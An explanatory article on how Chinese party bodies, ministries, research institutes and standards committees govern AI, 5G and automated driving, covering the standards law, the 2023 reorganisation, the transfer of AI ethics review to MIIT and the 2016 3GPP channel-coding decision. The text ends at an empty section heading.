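# Who governs strategic technologies in China: research institutes, industrial planners, standards bodies and AI safety

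## The bodies that plan, research, regulate and set standards

Several party and state bodies share authority over advanced technology in China. Commissions of the Chinese Communist Party set the broad aims. The State Council, the cabinet of the central government, turns those aims into national plans, and ministries and agencies write the rules that companies must follow. Below them, research institutes and expert committees do the technical work behind the rules. China has used this system for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, automated cars and artificial intelligence (AI). The same organisation often advises a ministry, helps to write a technical standard and then tests products against it.

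The division between party and state is less clear than an organisation chart suggests. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan's 2026 guide to China's AI bureaucracy, places real political power with the party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside state organisations. Sheehan writes that some lines of control exist only on paper and others only in practice. He also warns that outsiders find the internal politics and turf wars very hard to follow, so parts of his map are informed speculation. Formal powers are easier to establish because they appear in laws, plans and published rules.

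### Six powers and who holds them

Governing a technology involves at least six powers: setting the direction, funding the work, writing binding rules, writing standards, running tests, and deciding whether a product may go on sale. Setting the direction means deciding that the country will pursue a technology and to what end. Companies that break the binding rules risk a penalty. Standards sit below those rules and fix technical details, such as what a test measures and which result counts as a pass. Testing and approval are easy to confuse because a regulator may rely heavily on a laboratory's report, but only the regulator can block the product.

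| Power | Main holders | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | Party commissions; State Council | Strategies and national plans |
| Funding | Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST); National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Research projects; computing infrastructure |
| Writing binding rules | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of the internet, data and AI services; other ministries in their own fields | Regulations, often with several agencies as signatories |
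| Drafting standards | Expert committees under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC); Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other ministries for their industries | National and sector standards |
| Testing products | Institutes under MIIT; bodies under the CAC; state-backed laboratories | Evaluations and certificates |
| Approving or blocking | CAC for AI services; ministries and market regulators for goods | Registration before launch; action against products that fail a mandatory standard |

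The party commissions bring senior leaders together by subject. Xi Jinping used to chair the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which deals with the internet and data; according to Sheehan, his chief of staff Cai Qi chairs it now. A commission works through an office, which is often an agency with its own duties. The CAC, for example, regulates companies and also serves as the office of the cyberspace commission, which gives it fairly direct access to the leadership. Commissions seldom write detailed requirements. Sheehan observes that the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC issued nearly all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them supplied political direction and approval. The State Council issued the large development plans: the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI Plus plan of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.

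Of these bodies, the CAC comes closest to an ordinary AI regulator. It led the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and it set up a system requiring companies to register models and test them before release. For most of that time, it mainly wanted to keep AI from disrupting existing controls on what people read and write online, a political concern it calls "content security". According to Sheehan, in roughly the last two years the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to deal with psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

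The NDRC's influence comes from planning and funding. Its early role in AI was building computing capacity, first through the Eastern Data, Western Compute project and now through an integrated national computing network. It leads the implementation of AI Plus and reportedly coordinates AI policy among the ministries, though the leadership never made that role public. MIIT runs industrial and telecommunications policy. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through its subordinate institutes and standards bodies. MOST advises the leadership on research and funds major national projects, but has had little direct role in domestic AI regulation since 2023.

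The SAC, part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, controls the procedure for setting standards more than their content. It decides whether a proposed mandatory national standard may go ahead and numbers the finished text, but others write it. Sheehan also includes two more peripheral bodies: the Ministry of Public Security, for law enforcement, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, which takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

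Because their remits overlap, these agencies tend to issue important documents together. In June 2024 MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and the SAC jointly published a guide to AI standards, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The four agencies wanted more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, over 1,000 companies applying and promoting standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. The guide is mainly industrial policy, and its stated goal is to seize the development opportunities in the AI industry. Its scheme has seven parts, which range from terminology, chips and data to applications in farming and finance, and one of the seven covers safety and governance.

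### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) in that chapter's name means both "safety", or protection from accidental harm, and "security", or protection from deliberate harm. CSET notes that its translators choose "safety", "security" or both at their discretion. As a result, one diagram in the guide has the heading "Safety and governance" and the next has "Security and governance" for the same part of the scheme. Sheehan uses both words, separated by a slash, when he translates the name of a new standards working group.

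The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a committee for AI *anquan* may work on hacking, forbidden political content, accidents, or the possibility that people lose control of a very capable model. Foreign readers who take the term to mean "AI safety" in the sense common among Western researchers can credit an organisation with work on severe risks that it does not do, while those who take it to mean only "security" can miss such work where it exists. It is safer to judge an organisation by what it tests for than by its name.

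### Institutes that advise, draft and test

Public research bodies under MIIT do much of the ministry's technical work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) covers telecommunications and AI. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariats of several national standards committees, handling their daily business and managing their drafts. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) does policy research, and its institute for policy and regulation is also a legal service centre for the industries that MIIT oversees.

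China classes institutes of this kind as "public institutions" (事业单位). CSET explains that government departments create and lead these institutions, but that they are not government agencies and their employees are not civil servants. The state pays for most of them in full or in part, and a few rely entirely on private funding, though the government still leads them. CSET also says that public institutions do not generate income, which fits a school better than a ministry institute that sells testing to companies. None of these descriptions shows how much of any institute's budget comes from the state and how much from fees. The split matters because an institute that earns income from testing has a commercial interest in standards that require tests.

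An institute cannot fine a company or ban a product, but if its staff manage a committee's drafts, they see every proposal early and can shape the wording that others debate. An institute may also organise the industry that its ministry regulates. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of Chinese organisations that do work similar to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, says that CAICT is probably highly influential in the AI industry through its leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. CAICT also runs a testing platform, Fangsheng, which checks the output of AI systems for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", among other things. Companies can show good results to customers or officials, whether or not any rule required them to take the test.

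In April 2025 CCID completed *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* ("Research on AI ethics risks and governance"). The study sorts the risks into five groups: infringement of personal rights, discrimination, harm to society, problems of responsibility, and loss of control. It also compares the practice of international organisations, the European Union and the United States, and proposes improvements to China's approach. Four months later MIIT published a draft regulation on AI ethics. The timing suggests that the study fed into the draft, but this is weak evidence, and a ministry can have several institutes working on the same question.

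State-backed laboratories are further removed from the ministries. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* places CAICT inside MIIT but describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as government-backed research institutions. Both develop AI, and the government provides at least part of their funding. The Shanghai laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Although safety is not its stated focus, it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. BAAI contributes more through contacts than through tests. Its yearly conference has included a forum on AI safety with Chinese and foreign scientists, and senior figures there have expressed concern about extreme risks. Neither laboratory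 can oblige a company to do anything, so their influence depends on their scientific reputation and on how widely others adopt their tools.

### How a standard comes into being

The Standardization Law determines which technical documents have official standing and who may issue them. The legislature first passed it in 1988. The current text dates from 4 November 2017 and took effect on 1 January 2018. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, records three rounds of deliberation and a vote of 148 to one on its page *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. The English wording here comes from *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), a translation by SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China.

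Standards differ in who issues them and in how far they bind:

| Grade | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (code GB) | State Council approves it or authorises the approval | Everyone must comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary; the state encourages its use |
| Sector standard | The ministry in charge of the industry, which files it with the SAC | Voluntary |
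| Local standard | Standards authorities of provinces and some cities | Voluntary |
| Association standard | Societies, chambers of commerce, industry alliances | Binds members by agreement; others may adopt it |
| Enterprise standard | One company, or several together | Binds a company that declares it |

Suppose officials want a mandatory national standard on how a household robot must stop when it touches a person. The ministry responsible for the product, presumably MIIT, proposes it. Provincial standards authorities, associations, companies and individual citizens can also suggest a mandatory standard, and the SAC then decides together with the ministries concerned.

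Before anyone approves the project, the law calls for a survey of what agencies, companies, consumers and researchers need, and an assessment of whether the standard is necessary and practicable. The SAC also has to check that the subject is one Article 10 permits. That article limits mandatory standards to human health, the safety of life and property, national security, ecological security, and the basic needs of economic and social management. Most of that list involves *anquan*, which can be translated as "safety" or "security". SESEC's translators use "eco-environmental safety" in Article 1 and "eco-environmental security" in Article 10. A robot that might crush a hand plainly qualifies. A great deal of AI could also qualify on the wording, because "national security" and "social management" can be read broadly.

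Once the SAC has approved the project, the ministry organises the drafting. A technical committee, with members from the interested companies, institutes and agencies, writes the text and does the technical review. If no committee exists for the field, an expert group does this instead. The ministry collects comments on the draft, and the law also calls for experiments to confirm the requirements, so in this case someone should test whether robots can stop within the proposed distance. The State Council then approves the standard or authorises another body to do so. The SAC gives it a number and publishes it, and the public can read it free of charge. The authorities must normally re-examine a standard within five years and revise or abolish it if technology has made it outdated.

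A recommended national standard is drafted by a technical committee and issued by the SAC, without approval from the State Council. The process for a sector standard is shorter still. Where no recommended national standard covers the matter, a ministry may issue a sector standard itself and then only has to file the text with the SAC. A ministry that wants quick results and control over the wording therefore has a reason to prefer a sector standard, though it applies only within the ministry's own industry. Neither kind of standard may set requirements below those of a mandatory one.

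Under the law, the SAC organises a negotiation when ministries disagree over a standard. If that fails, the dispute can go to a coordination mechanism under the State Council. Under Article 23, the state also promotes the sharing of standards between civilian and military users, in both directions, so a foreign institute that helps to improve a Chinese test method cannot assume that only civilians will use it.

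### When a recommended standard binds

Nobody may manufacture, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Violators face penalties under the laws on product quality, trade inspection and consumer protection. The violation also goes on their credit record, and in serious cases they face prosecution. Recommended standards carry no such penalties, but companies often have to follow them anyway.

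The law is part of the reason. Article 27 requires a company to disclose which standards it follows, and its products must then meet them. If they don't, Article 36 makes the company liable in civil law, even if the standard was voluntary until the company disclosed it.

Regulation gives companies a stronger reason to follow standards. A regulation may require a company to prove that its model is *anquan* without specifying how to measure that, and a standard supplies the measurement. The CAC's system for AI models works much this way. Its rules require registration and testing before release, and technical standards set out how to test. A company could in principle invent its own tests, but few with a launch date to meet will try, because they would have to persuade the official handling their registration that those tests are as good as the standard ones.

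Buyers can also make a recommended standard binding through a contract. If a hospital or telephone operator names the standard in its call for tenders, every bidder has to meet it, and the winner is contractually bound to comply. When the buyer is a large state-owned company, a single purchasing department can impose the standard on much of a market.

So the letter T in a standard's code is a weaker guide for companies than it seems. A standard's practical force depends on whether a regulator or a major customer refers to it. Institutes and committees that cannot legislate can therefore have great influence, because a regulator may apply the test they write. But if no regulator cites the standard and no buyer asks for it, even a very thorough test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model is only advice.

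### The reorganisation of 2023

In March 2023 the party and the government changed how several responsibilities were divided among these bodies. According to the website of China's State Council, State Councillor Xiao Jie told lawmakers the changes were needed because international competition in science and technology and "external containment and suppression" required smoother leadership of the field.

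The main change was a new party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to the text in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the commission deliberates on national research strategy, decides on major research projects, coordinates the national laboratories and oversees the integration of civilian and military research. It replaced four leading groups. MOST became its executive office, much as the CAC serves the cyberspace commission, so a mainly governmental ministry now also works for the party leadership. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*, an early analysis, presumed that Xi Jinping would lead the commission. Sheehan names Ding Xuexiang as its leader. Ding is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group.

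MOST gave up much of its old work in exchange for its new position. Xinhua's bilingual *Plan for the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (2023) lists the transfers. Science policy for farming moved to the agriculture ministry, and policy on science for social development went to the NDRC, the environment ministry and the health commission, among others. MIIT took over planning for high technology and its industrialisation, as well as guidance of high-tech development zones and technology markets. Several centres that had managed research for MOST also moved, two of them to the National Natural Science Foundation, which itself stayed under MOST. The ministry kept basic research, the national laboratories, major science projects, research integrity and international scientific cooperation.

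Observers disagreed about whether MOST emerged stronger. CSET called it weakened, while the Asia Society expected a "leaner but more powerful" institution centred on research. The two judgements reflect different changes, since MOST administers fewer programmes than before but now prepares decisions for a party commission. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry is supposed to be the country's version of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He treats the comparison with some caution because MOST still helps allocate money.

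The same reform created the National Data Administration and put it under the NDRC. DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023), a translation from Stanford University, lists the duties it inherited. The CAC handed over the plan for a "Digital China", the promotion of smart cities and the sharing of important information resources. The NDRC's own departments handed over the digital economy, the national big data strategy and the layout of digital infrastructure. According to the official explanation, the arrangements for data security stayed broadly the same. In effect, the CAC kept policing data while the NDRC became responsible for putting it to economic use. Sheehan notes that the administration's first head came from the CAC, and wonders whether that was a political compromise.

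### How AI ethics review moved to MIIT

The reform plan did not mention AI ethics review, but within three years MIIT had also taken over the leading role in that area from MOST. In an ethics review, a committee examines a research or development project for possible harm before the work begins, as hospitals do with medical trials.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had the early lead. It was in charge of carrying out the 2017 AI plan, and in September 2021 it published ethical norms from the national expert committee on AI governance (*《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, "Ethical norms for new-generation AI released", 2021). The norms contained six basic principles and 18 more specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They were guidance and set out no procedures. In March 2022 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a policy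 document on ethics in all fields of science, which set the direction for what followed.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the trial measures for science and technology ethics review, introduced a review procedure that has been in force since 1 December 2023. The ministry issued the measures jointly with nine other bodies, with the consent of the new Central Science and Technology Commission. Organisations that work in ethically sensitive areas of the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a review committee. For seven kinds of especially risky research, a panel of outside experts must also check the committee's conclusion. Three of the seven concern AI: systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision systems for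 situations that pose safety or health risks. The ministry had the sole right to publish the list and to interpret the measures.

In August 2025 MIIT released a draft that covered only AI. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the co-drafters included the CAC, the NDRC and MOST. The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and became public in early April. The order of signatures shows that the lead passed from MOST to MIIT. MOST signed first in 2023, but in the list that GMT8 Press' *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process* (2026) reproduces, MIIT comes first and MOST fourth. The NDRC, the CAC and the central bank are new signatories, while the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which signed in 2023, is no longer on the list.

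Article 29 of the AI ethics measures, as given in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), leaves MOST to coordinate ethics supervision across all sciences and makes MIIT, together with other departments, responsible for AI. MIIT now interprets the measures. The two ministries, with others, jointly decide which AI projects need outside experts, a list MOST used to publish alone. MOST still runs the national platform where committees and high-risk projects must register. On AI specifically, Article 29 is hard to read as anything but a handover to MIIT, although SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) puts MOST first among the issuing ministries and stresses its coordinating role.

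No published reason explains the change. The simplest guess is that it followed from the 2023 reform, which had already given the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) the industrial side of high technology. MIIT's commentary, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the new measures as a refinement of MOST's general rules and does not mention a transfer. Its title pairs stronger AI ethics governance with the "high-quality development" of the industry. The measures include a whole chapter on services and promotion, which covers training, standards, risk-assessment tools and help for small companies. MIIT began piloting the measures in May in provinces that already host national zones for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

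The organisation that wants to do the work, such as a university or company, is still responsible for the first review. It sets up a committee of at least seven members, five of whom must attend a full review meeting. The committee assesses whether the project is fair, controllable and transparent, among other things, and normally decides within 30 days to approve it, demand changes or refuse. An organisation without a suitable committee turns to a service centre, which local authorities or ministries may set up within existing bodies. To prevent a conflict of interest, the same centre may not both review a project and re-examine it, a rule that does not appear in Geopolitechs' translation of the August 2025 draft. The rule is narrow, because a centre may still sell training and advice to the organisations whose projects it reviews.

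It is doubtful that this process would reliably catch severe risks from AI. The committee must ask whether a system can withstand extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation, both of which bear on loss of control. But the list of projects that require review by outside experts repeats the three AI items from 2023 almost unchanged, and none of them depends on how capable a model is or whether it could help someone build a weapon. A powerful chatbot would most likely fall under the item on public opinion. Even then, Article 26 may exempt it from the expert review if its developer must register under the rules for generative AI and those rules already make ethical compliance a condition. MIIT describes this as reducing the burden on companies. The decisive outside check on such a model would then be the CAC's registration system, which developed around content control.

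## How ministries and a research institute prepared 5G

China's planners, researchers and standard-setters all worked towards launching commercial fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks by 2020, built to a standard that the rest of the world would also use. The IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group connected them. IMT-2020 is the term for 5G at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The group gave ministries, companies and laboratories a common timetable and a common set of tests, but it could not make rules or grant licences.

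### The Promotion Group and its members

MIIT, the NDRC and MOST founded the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group in February 2013, building on an earlier group for 4G. The group's *IMT Vision towards 2020 and Beyond* (2014) lists two aims, to develop 5G technology in China and to make it easier to cooperate with foreign companies and organisations. According to the group's *5G Standard Research Status in China* (2015), more than 50 organisations had joined by October 2015, including the main mobile operators, equipment makers, universities and research institutes. The group had a secretariat, an expert committee and eight working groups. Four working groups studied requirements, radio spectrum, wireless technology and network technology; one handled patents; and three each dealt with an international standards body.

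People from industry held some of the posts. Shuangfeng Han led 5G research at an institute of the state-owned operator China Mobile and was vice chair of the working group on wireless technology, according to the author notes in *Towards the Standardization of Non-orthogonal Multiple Access for Next Generation Wireless Networks* (2018). The country's largest buyer of 5G equipment therefore had a say in which technologies the group studied.

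*China ramps up 5G research with 2020 commercial target* reports that CAICT, the MIIT institute for telecommunications, organised the first phase of the trials, in which operators and equipment makers took part. *Work Together for 5G* (Wang, 2017), a set of CAICT slides, calls the institute a "professional think-tank for the government" and a platform for the industry. The slides also give CAICT's forecast that 5G would directly produce 6.3 trillion yuan of economic output in 2030 and create eight million jobs. CAICT therefore organised tests of the technology and also supplied the economic case for it. This did little harm because 5G was an industrial programme and nobody expected CAICT to recommend stopping it.

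The aim of a single global standard broke with China's approach to 3G. Lei (2015), in a talk on China's 5G organisations, traces the 5G group back to a 3G promotion group, which produced the home-grown standard TD-SCDMA when China was trying to catch up. The ITU accepted TD-SCDMA as one of several 3G standards, but China was its only large market. China Mobile had to use it for its 3G network, while its two domestic rivals used foreign systems with a wider choice of phones. TD-SCDMA gave Chinese companies experience in designing a mobile system but little to export. This outcome probably influenced the 5G plans. MIIT's *Perspectives and research progress on 5G standard* (2015) commits the government to "integrating into international mainstream" and puts "global" in capitals.

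### From research grants to field trials

State research money came mainly through two programmes, a National Science and Technology Major Project and the 863 Program, a long-running fund for high technology. MIIT lists projects ranging from amplifiers and filters for base stations to network architecture, advanced coding and a platform for evaluating standards. Any company registered in China could take part, including foreign ones. In January 2016 MIIT held a meeting for more than 100 representatives to start the next stage. According to *MIIT Kicks Off 5G R&D Planning*, a notice from USITO, a trade office in Beijing for American technology companies, the Promotion Group coordinated the work and the Major Project led the research, and the purpose was to understand and contribute to international standards.

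The group had by then turned its general ambitions into testable targets. It wanted sensor networks to support a million connections per square kilometre, users in crowded places to get one gigabit per second, and time-critical uses such as connected cars to have a delay of about one millisecond over the radio link. It published its vision and requirements in May 2014, and papers on the overall concept and the architecture in 2015. The ITU completed its own vision for 5G in June 2015.

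The IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group (2016) presented a plan for the next stage, the trials, with a technology phase from 2015 to 2018 and then a product phase up to 2020. In the three steps of the technology phase, companies first tested individual techniques, then the performance of a complete design at a single base station, and finally several base stations working together as a network. From the second step on, all companies had to use the same test platform, requirements and frequencies so that their results would be comparable.

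Seven companies took part in the first step. Large antenna arrays that served many users at once let a cell carry more than eight times as much data as it did when serving one user at a time. New methods of sharing a channel tripled the number of connections. A high-frequency test with two devices reached a peak of 23 gigabits per second under favourable conditions, but indoor averages were between 4.3 and 7.7. The stated purpose of these tests included building consensus on standards, so the group was also collecting arguments for an international negotiation.

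That negotiation took place in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the industry body that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. The ITU sets the requirements for each generation and leaves the detailed specifications to 3GPP. *6G* (2024) lists the seven regional and national standards organisations that run 3GPP as partners: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, North America and South Korea. China's partner is the China Communications Standards Association. The work depends on contributions that companies submit as members of a partner organisation, according to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024). Governments do not negotiate the text. A topic normally starts as a study, which commits nobody to a standard, and the specifications follow in a numbered release.

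MIIT scheduled its 5G work around 3GPP's releases. Its 2015 timetable put the 5G studies in Release 14, the first 5G standard in Release 15 and the complete version in Release 16, with China's trials running at the same time. Chinese companies could therefore bring new test results to 3GPP while it was still deciding on the standard.

### Spectrum and the licences of 2019

The government kept control of the radio frequencies. In 2014 the group calculated that China had planned 687 megahertz of spectrum for mobile services and would need up to 1,000 megahertz more from 2020 onwards. For 5G it preferred the band around 3.5 gigahertz, where signals travel reasonably far and carry a lot of data, but satellite services already used part of that band. The group therefore planned a trial, due to finish in the first half of 2017, to find out whether 5G and satellite receivers could share the frequencies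 between 3.4 and 3.6 gigahertz. It also studied higher bands near 26 and 40 gigahertz.

In November 2017 MIIT reserved 3.3 to 3.6 and 4.8 to 5 gigahertz for 5G, largely the ranges that the Promotion Group had examined. The operators had meanwhile made their own plans. The Fast Mode's *China Mobile to Start 5G Trials in 2017* reports that China Mobile announced at one of the group's meetings that it would set up seven experimental base stations in 2017 and have 10,000 in operation by 2020. This gave equipment makers reason to expect that a state-owned customer would buy what they were developing. Only MIIT could authorize what the Promotion Group had prepared, and it issued commercial licences to China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Broadcasting Network on 6 June 2019, ahead of the 2020 target.

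### The 2016 decision on channel coding

Within China, the ministries could settle most disagreements. They could not do so in 3GPP, as the choice of channel codes in 2016 best illustrates. A radio signal picks up noise, so the transmitter adds extra bits that let the receiver find and correct errors. If it sends three bits for every bit of the message, the code has a rate of one third. A good code corrects many errors with few extra bits and a fast, cheap decoder.

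Three kinds of code competed to replace or succeed those of 4G:

- **Turbo codes**, which 4G already used for data and which LG and NEC supported.
- **Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes**, which Qualcomm of the United States supported. They check many small, overlapping groups of bits, and the decoder repeatedly compares the results until the errors disappear.
- **Polar codes**, which Huawei supported. They combine the bits so that some positions become very reliable and others nearly useless, and put the message in the reliable positions. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published the idea in 2009.

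The choice of coding scheme affected patent income as well as performance. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* notes that the basic LDPC patents had expired, while those on the newer polar codes were still in force. A company with many polar patents could expect licence fees from every 5G phone if 3GPP adopted its versions of the codes.

The companies argued over the choice of code at three meetings. In Gothenburg in August 2016, they compared the candidate codes and postponed the choice. They agreed to choose the code for the data channel, which carries users' content, at the next meeting in Lisbon that October, according to the chairman's notes in AccelerComm and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016).

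In Lisbon the options were LDPC alone, polar alone, LDPC with polar, and turbo with LDPC. According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei voted for polar alone. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, chose LDPC, and most Chinese manufacturers wanted LDPC with polar. The research firm China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarizes a slightly different account from Huang Ying, a vice president of Lenovo, who recalled that many Chinese and foreign companies supported LDPC. The two accounts are consistent if a vote for the combination counts as support for LDPC. Either way, Chinese companies did not unite behind Huawei's first choice, despite three years of joint preparation. At about three in the morning, the meeting accepted LDPC for large blocks of data and left the choice for small blocks open.

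The last round took place in Reno, Nevada, in November. Lenovo now supported polar codes, and the meeting adopted them for the control channel, which carries short instructions such as when a phone may transmit. 3GPP (2017) lists LDPC for data and polar codes for control among the essential functions of the new radio system. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research Group analysts who attended the meeting, called the result "an agreement of sorts". In China, Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) presented it as a major advance in Beijing's effort to take part in setting global standards.

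There was a technical case for splitting the codes this way. The candidates performed about equally well on long blocks, but supporters of polar codes claimed an advantage on short ones, and control messages are short. Chinese trials supplied some of the evidence. Eight days before the decision, the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group reported that polar coding had achieved a gain of 0.45 to 0.9 decibels, meaning a receiver gets the same reliability from a signal 10 to 19 percent weaker. Huawei (2016) had announced its own field trial a month earlier, continuing its tests within the group. The group's summary is a weak basis for choosing between the codes, because it gives a figure only for polar codes although the trial it describes also covered LDPC.

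The voting rule also limited what Chinese coordination could achieve. According to Huang, a proposal needs more than 71 percent of the votes, so opponents with 29 percent can stop it. A national bloc of that size could prevent an agreement that left its companies with nothing, but it would still need votes from many foreign companies to pass its own proposal.

Lenovo's change of position is the clearest sign that national considerations affected a vote. It became public in May 2018, when a post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu led to accusations that the company had betrayed Huawei. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded in an open letter. Caixin's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) reports that he said Lenovo first supported LDPC and then polar codes. In TechNode's translation, he added that Lenovo had considered the country's "overall industrial cooperation, innovation, and development"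 and had chosen polar codes although it had little polar-code technology of its own.

Liu wrote under public attack, shortly after the United States had banned exports to the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, so he had good reason to stress his patriotism. Huang gave a more commercial account, in which Huawei and Lenovo discussed their differences after Lisbon and the industry then reached a compromise. Neither executive mentioned an order from a ministry or from the Promotion Group, but a company defending its independence would be unlikely to disclose one. On the public evidence, pressure or persuasion led one Chinese company to change its position between October and November, and Huawei still failed to win the data channel.

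### The trouble with counting influence

People who want to measure a country's influence in 3GPP often count contributions, patents or leadership posts. The list of documents that 3GPP publishes for the Lisbon meeting shows how unreliable a count of contributions can be. Huawei's performance evaluation of channel codes and an Intel paper on coding each appear under two numbers, and other numbers are void. Huawei usually signs together with HiSilicon, its chip subsidiary, and some proposals have more than ten companies as joint authors. It is also not obvious which entries are Chinese, because Nokia's papers also carry the name of Alcatel-Lucent Shanghai Bell, Lenovo signs with its American subsidiary Motorola Mobility, and the Taiwanese company Asustek contributes through its Shanghai branch. Using the total would favor companies that submit the most documents, and would count a minor correction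 the same as a proposal that decides the design.

ABI Research searched Google Patents for LDPC codes and found that Samsung held the most patents, with Broadcom, Huawei and Marvell also among the larger holders and no company dominant. ABI calls these results indicative, because a keyword search does not establish which patents a 5G phone needs. The results do suggest that the labels "American code" and "Chinese code" were too simple, since Huawei also held LDPC patents.

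Counts of posts at least identify people with a defined task, though a chair who favours one side too openly loses the trust of the others. The channel-coding decision is a more direct but very narrow measure of influence. A company with strong state backing got the code it promoted into one of two channels, after a long contest with foreign companies that had comparable resources. Because this is a single decision, it cannot show how often such companies succeed.

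### The same model for 6G

MIIT set up the IMT-2030 (6G) Promotion Group in 2019, the year it issued the 5G licences. The group follows the 5G model of bringing operators, manufacturers, universities and institutes together well before the international standard exists. 3GPP's first studies of 6G are in Release 20.

By August 2025 the companies in 3GPP had agreed to take the LDPC and polar codes they already had as the baseline for the 6G study, according to 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), a working paper for a meeting in Bengaluru. Anyone who wants to depart from the split of 2016 therefore has to show that a different code is worth the change.

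A Chinese company, ZTE, now also manages part of the discussion. An employee of Apple moderated the talks on control-channel coding in Bengaluru. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025) lists ZTE and Apple as joint moderators at the Prague meeting in October, and 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), written for the Gothenburg meeting in February, names only ZTE. A moderator summarises what the companies want and drafts proposals for them to discuss. This role carries much the same influence as the secretariat of a Chinese technical committee, but the other companies can reject the draft. By early 2026 the work on coding was still a study, and 3GPP had not yet fixed a 6G standard.

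### Why foreign companies took part

Chinese and foreign manufacturers both had a commercial reason to cooperate. China had 849 million 4G users in April 2017, which Wang puts at 41 percent of the world total, so foreign manufacturers had a strong reason to avoid a separate Chinese standard. Huawei and ZTE needed to make equipment that operators abroad would buy. With one standard, they could all spread the cost of chips and phones over a far larger market.

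The Promotion Group signed formal agreements with South Korea's 5G Forum in 2013, Europe's 5G partnership in September 2015 and Japan's 5G forum in June 2016. In 5G PPP's *Leading 5G Visionary Organizations in Europe and China to Cooperate*, Werner Mohr, who chaired the European partnership's board, said that knowing China's requirements would help European planning and that the agreement would support consensus before standards work began. The agreements covered exchanges of plans and research. They did not require either side to accept the other's technology, and companies could still compete in 3GPP.

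3GPP publishes its documents free of charge, so a foreign company could see what its Chinese rivals were proposing. Lenovo's votes had been public for about 18 months before they caused a scandal. This openness made it harder for any government to arrange a result in private, but it also exposed companies to punishment at home for their votes, as Chinese companies at later meetings would know from Lenovo's case.

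The companies could also check one another's technical claims. Before comparing the codes, they agreed on the noise model, the code rates and the message lengths. For the Lisbon meeting, MediaTek submitted a paper on sharing simulation data, and InterDigital followed with a summary. An engineer who doubted Huawei's figures could rerun the simulation without visiting a Chinese laboratory. The field trials in China were harder to repeat, so outsiders gave them less weight. Unlike tests of whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, these comparisons didn't require anyone to reveal anything dangerous, and a good result helped to sell the product.

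## Safety standards for automated driving

MIIT approached automated driving much as it had approached 5G, with industrial plans, trials and a programme of standards. But self-driving cars can kill people, and this programme led to a binding safety rule. On 4 August 2026 the ministry announced GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. MIIT also decides which vehicles may enter the market, so it can refuse a car that fails the standard.

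Engineers grade driving automation by how much the human still has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The new standard covers Levels 3 and 4, which are defined in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), a summary of MIIT's account by the state newspaper Global Times. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself within specific limits, but a driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, or high automation, the system handles every driving task within a set area without a driver, so the vehicle must reach safety on its own when something goes wrong.

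### What manufacturers must do

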